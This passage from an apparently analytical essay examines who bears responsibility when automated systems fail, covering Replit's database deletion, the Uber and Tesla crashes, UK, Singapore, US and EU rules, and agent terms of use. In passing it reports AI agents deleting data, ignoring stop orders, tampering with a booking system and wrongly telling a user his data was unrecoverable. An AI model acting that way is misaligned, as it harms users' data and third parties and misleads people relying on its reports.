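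The argument about live access is much weaker. Replit gave each app one database, and the agent had to change it to build the app. To withhold access, Lemkin would have had to learn that the two versions shared their data and then set up a second database himself. The forum user who tried this lost a database in the process.

A backup already existed. Before the incident, Neon, the company that hosted Replit's databases, described how Replit could restore an app's data to any point in a period of typically up to seven days. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation also said that a rollback included database changes. Lemkin could have read this, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that said his data was gone. But he had asked the agent, the part of the product that Replit had given him for asking questions. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent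 snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad acknowledged that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. A more trusting user might have accepted its answer until the seven days had passed, when the data could have become unrecoverable.

Replit could have prevented this by putting a restore button beside any notice of a large deletion. The button would have worked whatever the agent said. Replit already had the saved data, so most of the hard work was done.

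Separating the databases took more effort. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* explains that Replit first used a single database because it made changes simpler. With two, each change of structure has to be copied from the test database to the live one, and Replit uses a conventional program for this so that the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Masad's team started the rollout over a weekend, but the work had probably begun earlier. An undated Replit post that Plushcap summarises, apparently from the spring of 2025, already lists separate databases as an upcoming feature.

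Even so, the platform could do this more cheaply than its users. Suppose a non-programmer needs five hours to learn about the problem and set up a second database, which is worth $75 at $15 an hour (these figures are invented). If the automatic version costs Replit $2 million, like the safeguards in the inbox example, it is cheaper once about 27,000 people would otherwise do the work themselves. This comparison favors the users, because it assumes they all know they have a problem and none loses a database while trying to fix it.

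## Driving automation: from the watching driver to the manufacturer

Replit's agent damaged only data, and a backup existed. Car makers also ask people to watch a machine that usually works, but a lapse on the road can kill a stranger, so courts and legislators have already had to decide who is responsible. Arizona prosecutors charged only the person who was supposed to be watching. A Florida jury divided the fault between a driver and a manufacturer. The British Parliament has passed a law that can free the person from having to watch at all.

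### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. Police determined that she was watching *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

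The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicyclist, and never predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator, Vasquez, instead. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

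The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators ruled out her licence, her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, so more training in how the software worked would probably not have saved Herzberg. The investigators called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine because it seldom fails.

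They also held that Uber had contributed to the crash. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving tests without fully replacing them, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked what they were doing. After the crash, Uber put the second operator back, made Volvo's braking available during tests and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, most of which it could have done before.

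In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since she had working brakes and chose to look at her phone. But Uber, which was both the developer and the deployer, had removed several safeguards that might have made up for her lapse. She was also better placed to keep watch than almost any user of an AI agent, because she was trained and had only one task. If a company can't rely on an operator like her to keep watching, it can hardly rely on a customer who is doing something else.

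### A customer who knew the rules

George McGee was such a customer. He bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019 because he thought its driving features would help on the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. Its Autopilot could steer within a lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The Society of Automotive Engineers classifies this as Level 2 automation, in which the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to act.

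On 25 April 2019, McGee was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

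McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that spotting a stop sign was his job, but that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Someone can evidently know that they must supervise a machine and still rely on it to catch what they miss.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They had sued McGee separately and settled, Fortune (2025) reports. Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but she let the jury consider whether Tesla had designed the car badly and failed to warn its driver.

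| What the plaintiffs criticised | Their argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where Autopilot works | The manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road | Restricting a feature by location was not industry custom in 2019 |
| How the car checks attention | It sensed hands on the wheel and did not use a camera to see whether the driver was watching | Monitoring drivers by camera was not industry custom either |
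| When the car brakes | It did not brake for obstacles outside its lane | No car in the world could have done so at the time |
| Warnings | Drivers could not easily get at the warnings in the manual | Tesla gave clear and repeated warnings, which McGee neither read nor followed |

Tesla's answers come from its motion asking Bloom to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025). The argument about inaccessible warnings appears in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025). Tesla put its manual on the car's touchscreen, and the two sides disputed whether McGee had ever read it.

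The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing. One commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2017, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, found the name "Autopilot" misleading. However, in a German survey that Tesla commissioned, only 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial, and he said Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase. He had probably watched online videos, including one of people driving a Tesla without using their hands. The marketing is therefore better evidence that Tesla encouraged drivers in general to trust Autopilot too much than that it misled McGee.

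### What Tesla could see

The car issued a "strikeout" when a driver ignored its warnings to pay attention. McGee had 23 of them in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

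The parties agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. But Tesla had a record of him repeatedly failing to supervise Autopilot over the previous three months, and it could have suspended his access. It could also compare him with its other customers. NHTSA investigated Autopilot crashes across Tesla's cars and concluded that the system's controls did not ensure that drivers paid attention. Tesla later recalled the cars to strengthen those controls, but it did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

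No one can be sure that any of this would have prevented the crash, and this is Tesla's best argument. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers run the same stop sign. One expert, Mary Cummings, thought Tesla's later recall would "probably" have got him suspended from Autopilot that day, but she could not be sure he would then have left his phone alone.

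### How the jury divided the bill

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett lists the separate awards to Benavides Leon's parents and to Angulo.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59m |
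| Compensation for Angulo | $70m |
| Total compensation | $129m |
| Tesla's share (33 per cent of $129m) | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200m |
| Tesla's total | $242.57m |

McGee's share of the compensation comes to $86.43 million. He was not a defendant and will not pay it (The Express Tribune, 2025), so under this verdict the victims cannot collect two-thirds of their compensation from anyone, apart from whatever he had paid in the settlement. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than make up for a loss, account for more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

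The percentages measure blame, not who could most easily have prevented the crash. McGee could have prevented it by looking up. Tesla could have suspended drivers after repeated strikeouts to reduce the risk from McGee and every other customer who behaved as he did.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, asking it to throw out the verdict or at least the punitive damages. Tesla has also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes, which would reduce the $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026 (Curley, 2026).

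Business groups support Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that Tesla added one helpful technology and the jury punished it for not adding more. Manufacturers might respond by leaving such technology out. The brief also notes that a car which brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. This trade-off is real, and automated checks face a similar one between missed dangers and needless blocks. But it is a weaker objection to suspending a driver who has ignored the warnings 23 times. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

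Even if the verdict survives, it is an uncertain guide to future cases. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver who sued had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. A jury might be much less generous to a user who deletes their own files than to someone harmed by another person's agent.

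### The British alternative

In both American cases, the question of who should have prevented a death arose only after it had happened. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) settles most of that question in advance. A car maker that wants to relieve drivers of watching the road must first get the government to authorise the vehicle.

To qualify, the vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. It counts as autonomous only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. It must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, and how a person switches it on and off. A car could therefore qualify on motorways but not on country lanes.

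Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the company behind the software. This company is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to meet the test. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. If the vehicle breaks a traffic law, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. When a vehicle travels without anyone who could take over, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

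Otherwise, the person in the car becomes the "user-in-charge". UK Parliament defines this as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while the authorised feature is engaged. The user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives. This immunity covers signals and lights, for instance, but not the person's condition or qualifications, so someone who is drunk or has no licence can't rely on it.

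If the car needs the person to drive again, it issues a "transition demand", a request to take control within a set period. Responsibility then moves as follows.

| Moment of the journey | What the person must do | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feature is on | Drive | The person |
| The feature is on, in an authorised place | Stay fit and able to take over, without having to watch the road | The self-driving entity |
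| The car has issued a transition demand | Prepare to take control and then take it | The self-driving entity, whose car must keep driving safely |
| The person has taken control | Drive as a careful and competent driver would | The person, except for an offence that results only from what the car did before |
| The period ends and the person has not responded | Take control | The person loses the immunity, but the car must still deal with the situation safely |

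The government must also set requirements for the demand. Anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge must be able to perceive it, including people with disabilities, and it must give them enough time to get ready. Neither American car came close to meeting these requirements. Uber's system relied on Vasquez to act with 1.2 seconds left. McGee's Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed an alert on a screen he wasn't looking at.

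The immunity would not have helped either of them, because both cars needed a person to watch them. Neither car could have received an authorisation, so both people would legally have remained ordinary drivers. The Act relieves people only where the government has accepted that the vehicle is safe without their monitoring. It does much less for the driver of a Level 2 car, who must keep up the sort of attention Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

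The limits on marketing do give such drivers some protection. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company may not use certain designated terms for a vehicle unless it has an authorisation. The Act also restricts marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. A British court would not need to ask whether a particular driver had seen the advertisement, a point on which the evidence about McGee was weak.

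The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but ministers had to write detailed regulations before the provisions on the user-in-charge could take effect. At the time, the law firm Ashfords thought self-driving vehicles might be on British roads as early as 2026. In June 2025 the government was aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, after pilot services. The immunity has therefore not yet been tested in practice.

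### Whether driving rules suit software agents

Most AI agents resemble a Level 2 car. They do nearly all the work, but the developer still tells the user to watch. Some now fall between the two British categories. Claude Code's auto mode lets a programmer leave the agent alone for hours, but Anthropic recommends a personal review of high-stakes changes. Under the British approach, a company would have to choose one category. To tell users they needn't watch, it would have to prove that the product is safe unwatched and take responsibility for how it behaves.

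Three features of driving make such a rule workable, and general agents lack all of them.

A driving feature has a bounded task. Stop signs mean the same thing for everyone, so a regulator can test whether a car obeys them. But nobody could certify that an agent tidies inboxes correctly, because two people with identical inboxes may want different messages kept. Developers can still give an agent a bounded task by limiting what it can do. A regulator could meaningfully test an agent that only files receipts and has no permission to send or delete anything.

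Drivers also have a licence, which gives a car maker some assurance that they can take over. A licence is only a minimum, since Vasquez and McGee could both drive well and failed because they weren't looking. Users of agents don't need a licence, which limits what an agent can reasonably hand back to them. Many could not take over a half-finished database migration, though they could still say which records they want to keep.

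The third difference is that no British minister has to approve an agent before people use it, so developers largely judge their own products, and the result depends on the standard they choose. Judging by Anthropic's experiment with testers, its automated check performs much better than people as they typically behave. But the British standard for cars is a careful and competent driver, and Anthropic did not compare its check with a careful and competent supervisor. Approval would also be harder to keep up to date, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent several times a year.

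One argument for applying the lower standard to agents is that, if most users miss most dangers, requiring them to keep watching until a machine matches an expert allows more harm in the meantime. This supports letting the machine do the checking, but it does not mean the developer's work is finished, since somebody must still deal with the consequences when the check misses a dangerous command.

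### The rules that carry over

The British requirements for a transition demand would suit agents well. Agents could usually meet them more easily than cars, because an agent about to delete 200 emails can nearly always wait for an answer, whereas a car can't stop for a day in the middle of a motorway. The agent should therefore ask in a way the user will notice and understand, and do nothing irreversible if no answer comes. A few tasks, such as paying a bill, have deadlines, so the safe response to silence sometimes depends on the task.

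A person should also be able to take control back from the car. A British authorisation has to specify how a person disengages the automated driving feature, so a car that ignored orders to stop, as Summer Yue's agent did, would be unlikely to get one.

The most useful lesson from the Florida case is that Tesla could tell when a driver had stopped supervising. Some developers of agents could do the same. An agent could detect that someone has approved 50 prompts within a second of each appearing, and then hold back the riskier actions. This would be harder for a project like OpenClaw, whose software runs on other people's computers, though the program could measure approval times locally without reporting them to anyone. The agent would also have to avoid penalizing users who approve quickly because the actions are harmless.

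Tesla's manual excluded roads like Card Sound Road, but its software still let drivers use automation on them. Similarly, developers of AI agents, including OpenClaw's, often advise against uses that their products permit. When a developer knows that a use is unsafe and the software can recognise it, blocking that use is more reliable than warning against it in a guide.

A lawsuit like *Benavides* is a poor way to enforce any of this for ordinary users. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and only very large damages could justify paying for the lawyers and expert witnesses. Someone who has lost $200 worth of emails will not hire an expert to reconstruct what the agent did just before the loss. The British immunity would do little for that person either, because it mainly prevents prosecution, which people don't face for losing their own files.

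## Singapore's framework and terms of use: responsibility placed on users

Someone who loses $200 to an agent's mistake is unlikely to take the developer to court. How much they get back will depend mostly on the terms they accepted at sign-up and their bank card's rules. Developers' terms leave nearly all the responsibility with the user. Singapore's government also wants users to take responsibility, but it asks organisations to prepare them first.

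### Singapore's guidance

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework is meant for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* groups it with Singapore's other non-binding guidelines.

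The framework has four dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront, by choosing suitable jobs for an agent and limiting the tools and data it can reach.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable, by giving people defined responsibilities and requiring their approval at important points.
- Implement technical controls and processes, such as testing an agent before release and monitoring it afterwards.
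- Enable end-user responsibility.

Despite its name, the fourth dimension mostly sets out duties for the organisation. IMDA reasons that because users rely on agents, they share accountability for them. It suggests that users should behave responsibly, attend any required training, follow the organisation's policies and report faults promptly. An organisation may also ask them to double-check everything the agent tells them. But the organisation should first tell users what the agent can do, what data it can reach, what they are responsible for and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

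What else the organisation should provide depends on the user. Customers who deal with a company's agent, for example to get a refund, mainly need information. Employees who use agents in their own work should also get training in how agents commonly fail, along with refresher courses and enough practice to keep their basic skills.

The person with the untidy inbox fits neither description. Their agent works for them rather than for a company they are dealing with, and they have no employer to train them. In IMDA's terms they are both the deployer and the end user, so they would have to test the agent, limit its access and monitor it themselves.

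### What organisations do for their users

IMDA recognises that people asked to supervise an agent may not be able to. It calls continuous human oversight of every task impractical at scale. In the May version, it added a warning, absent from the January version, that people who use agents to "vibe code" may lack the expertise to review the result. It tells organisations to make sure their reviewers have that expertise.

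The revised guidance recommends measuring whether supervision works. An organisation can track how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they answer, since very few rejections or very fast answers may mean they have stopped reading the requests. As with Claude Code's approval rates, these patterns may also mean the agent is usually right. If a supervisor can't be reached, IMDA suggests blocking the action by default.

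One of IMDA's case studies shows how an organisation can spare its users most of the work of overseeing an agent. Dayos, a software company in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its staff's requests for IT help. Before switching the agent on, Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

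| Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | The agent proposes a solution and the employee confirms it or objects |
| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection between two systems | The agent proposes a repair and a qualified engineer approves it |
| 10% | Changing security settings | People do the work without the agent |

An employee who needs a new password only has to judge whether the proposed solution suits them. Dayos doesn't ask them to approve a security change, and a reviewer regularly checks a sample of the automated cases. This is similar to the arrangement in the inbox example that was least demanding for the user, where safeguards provided most of the protection and the user answered one question.

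Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for example, it tells the user that the original will not change. It also asks for approval again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed similar ones. IMDA describes CodeBuddy as a tool for Tencent's engineers, who could work out many of these commands without help. A plain warning would have been more useful to Luo, the consultant whose documents Tencent's QClaw erased, than it is to those engineers.

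Organisations can also introduce an agent gradually. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, first limited its coding agents to its own employees and low-risk systems, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. GovTech used that period to set up monitoring and reduce the mental effort of approving actions. A private user could start with a small test inbox, as Summer Yue did, but wouldn't have a technical team to study the results.

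IMDA advises organisations to keep OpenClaw off any main work or personal device that holds sensitive data and not to leave it unsupervised for long. It also recommends enforcing approvals through the system, because an agent may "forget" an instruction in a prompt. This advice is sound, and system-enforced approvals would have protected Yue's emails. But a security team can set up a spare computer much more easily than a retiree who queued to have OpenClaw installed on their only computer.

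### What the terms require

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, contain a similar list of duties for users in a section on "dots" and other agentic features. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes dots as autonomous agents and dates the new duties to 30 September.

| Subject | What OpenAI requires | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
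| Access | Decide what access and authority to give the agent, and take responsibility for what it does on the user's behalf | What each permission allows |
| Supervision | Set clear instructions and limits, and review the agent's actions and messages | Which actions could do serious harm |
| Purchases | Give suitable guidance on what to buy, monitor accounts and take responsibility for transactions | Whether the agent can pay as well as search |
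| Payment errors | Raise them promptly with the bank or payment provider | What the bank will accept as an error |
| Connected apps | Use them at their own risk, and add only apps they know and trust | What the app will do with their data |

OpenAI asks for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". The flexible wording makes sense because a fixed list of checks would suit some tasks badly. However, users who don't know an agent's capabilities can't easily judge what oversight is appropriate, and they may find out only after something has gone wrong.

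Just reading the terms takes some effort. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) states that everyone using ChatGPT agent has agreed to three documents: the usage policies, the service terms and the terms of use. OpenAI also tells users to review the terms and privacy policy of any app they connect. Paying with ChatGPT Wallet adds another set of terms and another privacy notice. Someone who wants an agent to book a restaurant table and pay the deposit could have seven documents to read.

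If the agent causes a loss, the user may recover little from OpenAI. ConductAtlas reports that, as far as the law allows, OpenAI excludes liability for lost data and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 and the user's payments over the last 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could claim at most $240, and a free user at most $100. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) refer people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area to a separate version, so this cap may not apply to them.

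Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 were similar. They made users responsible for the actions Claude takes at their request and told them not to rely on those actions without checking them. The liability cap was $100 or six months' payments, which would be $120 for the same $20 subscription. But the two companies' products differ more than their contracts do. Anthropic prohibits its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, from making purchases, while OpenAI allows agents to make them and holds the user responsible. If Anthropic's ban works, it protects even users who have never read the terms from unwanted purchases.

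In its marketing for ChatGPT's agent mode, OpenAI described the user's position more positively, promising that "you're always in control". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*, OpenAI meant that ChatGPT asks permission before important actions and that the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task.

These controls are useful and consistent with the terms. But a customer will probably take the promise to mean that nothing important can go wrong without their permission. Under the terms, users control the agent's access and instructions and are responsible for the results. The terms also require users to review the agent's actions, which they can't do without seeing and understanding them, but the promise covers only control and intervention.

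### The case for holding users responsible

The best argument for user responsibility is that users know what they want. If someone asks an agent to find a good vacuum cleaner, only that person knows whether $600 is too much, and they can say so in a few words. IMDA accordingly suggests letting users set their own approval thresholds, such as a price above which the agent has to ask. But knowing their budget doesn't help users predict that an agent asked to compare prices might also place an order. The argument therefore supports making users responsible for stating their wishes, but doesn't settle who should make sure that the agent follows them.

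Users also choose to delegate. Adults take up many risky activities without a guardian, and treating them as incapable is disrespectful and expensive. Strict rules for everyone would also burden people who can manage an agent well. This is a serious argument when users understand the choice. Someone who lends a cleaner a house key knows roughly what is in the house, but a person who clicks "allow" to let an agent use their browser may have forgotten that it holds two bank cards and is logged in to their email. If the agent then buys something, it is hard to say that the person agreed to the purchase.

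A more practical argument for placing responsibility on users is that they control what the agent can access. The developer doesn't know which cards a person has saved, but the user can remove them, withdraw the permission or give the agent a prepaid card with $50 on it. The prepaid card is a good precaution for users who think of it, because it limits the loss whatever the agent does. However, the developer designs the screen where the user grants access. The developer can separate permission to read a shop's website from permission to pay there, and turn the second off by default. If the screen combines the two, users can't let the agent read the site without also letting it pay.

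Another argument is that whoever benefits from the agent should bear the losses it causes. The user saves an hour of shopping, and if somebody else pays for the mistakes, the user will delegate jobs that aren't worth the risk. But the developer benefits too, from the subscription and perhaps from a reputation for agents that finish the job. The argument therefore supports splitting the losses between them, and it strongly supports protecting third parties, who get no benefit from the agent.

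### Users as employers

The law already makes people answer for those who act on their behalf. An employer generally pays for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, and a company must honour contracts that its purchasing manager is authorised to sign. If delegating removed responsibility, people would delegate whatever they didn't want to answer for. A user who uses software to do an employee's work should arguably be responsible for what it does in the same way.

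But employers who carry this responsibility also have powers that private users lack. They choose their employees, train them, watch their work over months and can dismiss them. An employee who ignores an instruction may have to answer for it personally, while an AI agent has no money and no legal duties. A user can stop using the agent but can't retrain or inspect its model.

The law also treats employees differently from outside businesses. People who hire a removal company don't usually pay when its driver carelessly damages a neighbour's wall, because the company controls how its drivers work. A private ChatGPT subscriber is more like the removal company's customer than like an employer. An employer is a much better comparison for a bank that deploys agents under its own rules, and in that case the comparison leads to IMDA's conclusion that the deploying organisation remains accountable.

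### Whether protection makes people careless

The last argument describes what economists call moral hazard, when people take less care because somebody else bears the loss. In an invented example, an agent makes a wrong purchase costing $600 in one order out of 100. Checking an order thoroughly takes ten minutes, worth $2.50 at $15 an hour, and catches half the mistakes.

A user who bears the whole loss saves an average of $3 per order by checking (0.01 × 0.5 × $600), so the check is worth their time. If protection limits their loss to the first $50, the saving falls to 25 cents and a sensible person stops checking.

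The result depends on the user's ability, though. Someone who catches fewer than about 42 per cent of the mistakes wastes time by checking, even if they bear the whole loss. In the programming experiment, people fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects. Making such users bear the loss would punish them for mistakes without giving them a good reason to check, and practice without feedback might not improve their ability much.

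Users who bear even a small share of the loss have enough reason to make quick checks. A ten-second look at the price takes about four cents' worth of the user's time. If it catches half the mistakes, it is worthwhile for someone with only $50 at stake. A rule that made careless users pay a small, fixed part of the loss would therefore keep unskilled people doing the checks they can do well. US law already has a similar rule for stolen credit cards.

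### An unwanted vacuum cleaner

Suppose someone who only wants a recommendation asks a browser agent to find a good vacuum cleaner. The agent picks a $600 model and orders it from an honest shop, using a card saved in the browser.

An organisation that followed IMDA's guidance would have made the agent ask for approval before paying, because IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should require it. Under OpenAI's terms, the user is responsible for transactions made on their behalf and should raise any error with the bank. The user could object that the agent had no instruction to buy anything, but this would recover the money only if OpenAI agreed to pay or a court ordered it to.

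The bank will want to know whether the customer authorised the payment. Lawmakers wrote the rules on authorisation for people and stolen cards, and it is unsettled how those rules apply to an AI agent.

In the United States, the answer depends partly on the type of card. Debit cards are covered by the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E. These define an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the customer initiates without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or its details, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. In an example from the official commentary, a relative or co-worker spends more than the customer allowed, and the customer has to pay the full amount.

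If the bank treats the agent like that relative, the user pays for the vacuum cleaner. The bank could also argue that the agent is just a tool, so the customer made the payment. The user's best reply is that they saved the card in the browser for their own use and never gave it to the agent. That reply is plausible if the user asked the agent to compare prices, but it would fail if they typed the card number into the chat and told the agent to go shopping.

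The Truth in Lending Act limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But the use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or "apparent" authority. Authority is apparent when the customer's own conduct made it look as though that person had permission. An agent working in the customer's browser, with the customer's saved card and delivery address, might well appear to have permission.

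Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer agreed to it in the way they had arranged with the bank. A record that someone used the card doesn't necessarily prove that they agreed. If the customer confirmed the payment in their banking app, they will struggle to deny consent, even if they tapped the button out of habit. The customer has a better case if the shop charged a saved card without asking for confirmation. The bank might still argue that a customer who lets software operate a browser with saved cards has agreed to what it does there.

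British consumers have another remedy that doesn't depend on authorisation. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason, although they may have to pay for the return. This would solve the problem of the vacuum cleaner, whoever was at fault. The right doesn't cover accommodation booked for specific dates, such as a hotel room for a particular weekend. American federal law gives no general right to return online purchases, so American buyers depend on the shop's own policy.

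### Careless and vulnerable customers

If a payment counts as unauthorised, both countries treat careless customers generously. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer's negligence can't increase what they owe. Someone who writes a PIN on their debit card has the same protection as someone who memorises it. Prompt reporting matters more, since a customer who waits too long can lose much of that protection.

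In Britain, a bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent with their card or password. But for an unauthorised online purchase, the customer usually owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

An authorised payment gets much less protection, however confused the customer was. Britain made an exception in October 2024, when it began requiring banks to reimburse most people tricked by fraudsters into sending a bank transfer. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, and it can deduct up to £100 from the refund. Neither rule applies if a vulnerability, such as dementia or a recent bereavement, made it harder for the customer to protect themselves from the scam.

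This is a sensible way to treat people who differ in their ability to take care. It requires basic caution from customers and has them bear a small share of the loss, and it waives both requirements for people who can't meet them. However, it covers only fraud by bank transfer. It wouldn't cover an agent's purchase of a vacuum cleaner from an honest shop, because the shop committed no fraud and the payment was by card.

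Whether the user gets a refund therefore depends almost entirely on whether they authorised the payment, which is hard to answer for a user who can't tell what they have allowed the agent to do. They may truthfully tell the bank that they gave the agent access to their browser, without realising that this could lose them the refund.

The payment rules also put the cost on parties that can do little to prevent the mistake. If the bank refunds the user, it bears the loss or tries to recover the money from the shop, which delivered what the agent ordered. The developer, which decided whether the agent could use saved cards without asking, pays nothing. A bank could refuse payments from agents or require customers to confirm each one, but it can't make the agent distinguish comparing products from buying them.

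### California's law on autonomous AI

None of these rules deals with a company or user who blames the agent itself, but a California law does. AB 316, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, covers lawsuits over harm that an AI system allegedly caused. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

California's AB 316 covers users as well as developers. If the man whose agent tampered with the gym bookings had lived in California, and the person who lost a place had sued him, he could not have defended himself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the law preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. He could still have argued that nobody who asks for a place in a fitness class expects an attack on the booking system. A developer would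 find that argument harder to make, since it can test how its agent behaves when a class is full.

AB 316 therefore prevents developers from using an agent's autonomy as an excuse, but it doesn't determine how much a developer, a deployer and a user should each pay. It also leaves in place the liability caps in developers' terms. The person who lost the place in the class never agreed to a cap, so they could sue the developer for the full loss. A user whose files the agent deleted might win the same argument about autonomy but still recover no more than $240.

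## European Union law: duties of providers, employers and private users

In the European Union, such a cap could not reduce what a developer owes a private person for files that a defective agent deleted, provided the agent came onto the market after 9 December 2026. This rule comes from a new law on defective products, which settles who pays after something has gone wrong. Another law, the AI Act, tries to prevent harm by dividing oversight between the developer that supplies an AI system, which it calls the "provider", and the organisation that uses the system. The Act has been in force since August 2024, though some of its duties start much later, and it covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based.

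### Oversight at work

The Act's most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

If an employer used a high-risk agent to shortlist applicants, the work would divide as follows.

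| What oversight needs | The provider must | The employer must |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Enable the supervisor to understand what the agent can and cannot do | Choose a competent supervisor and make sure they have the training |
| Observation | Enable the supervisor to monitor the agent, notice anomalies and interpret its results | Monitor the agent as the instructions describe and keep its logs for at least six months |
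| Control | Let the supervisor disregard or reverse a result | Give the supervisor the authority to do so |
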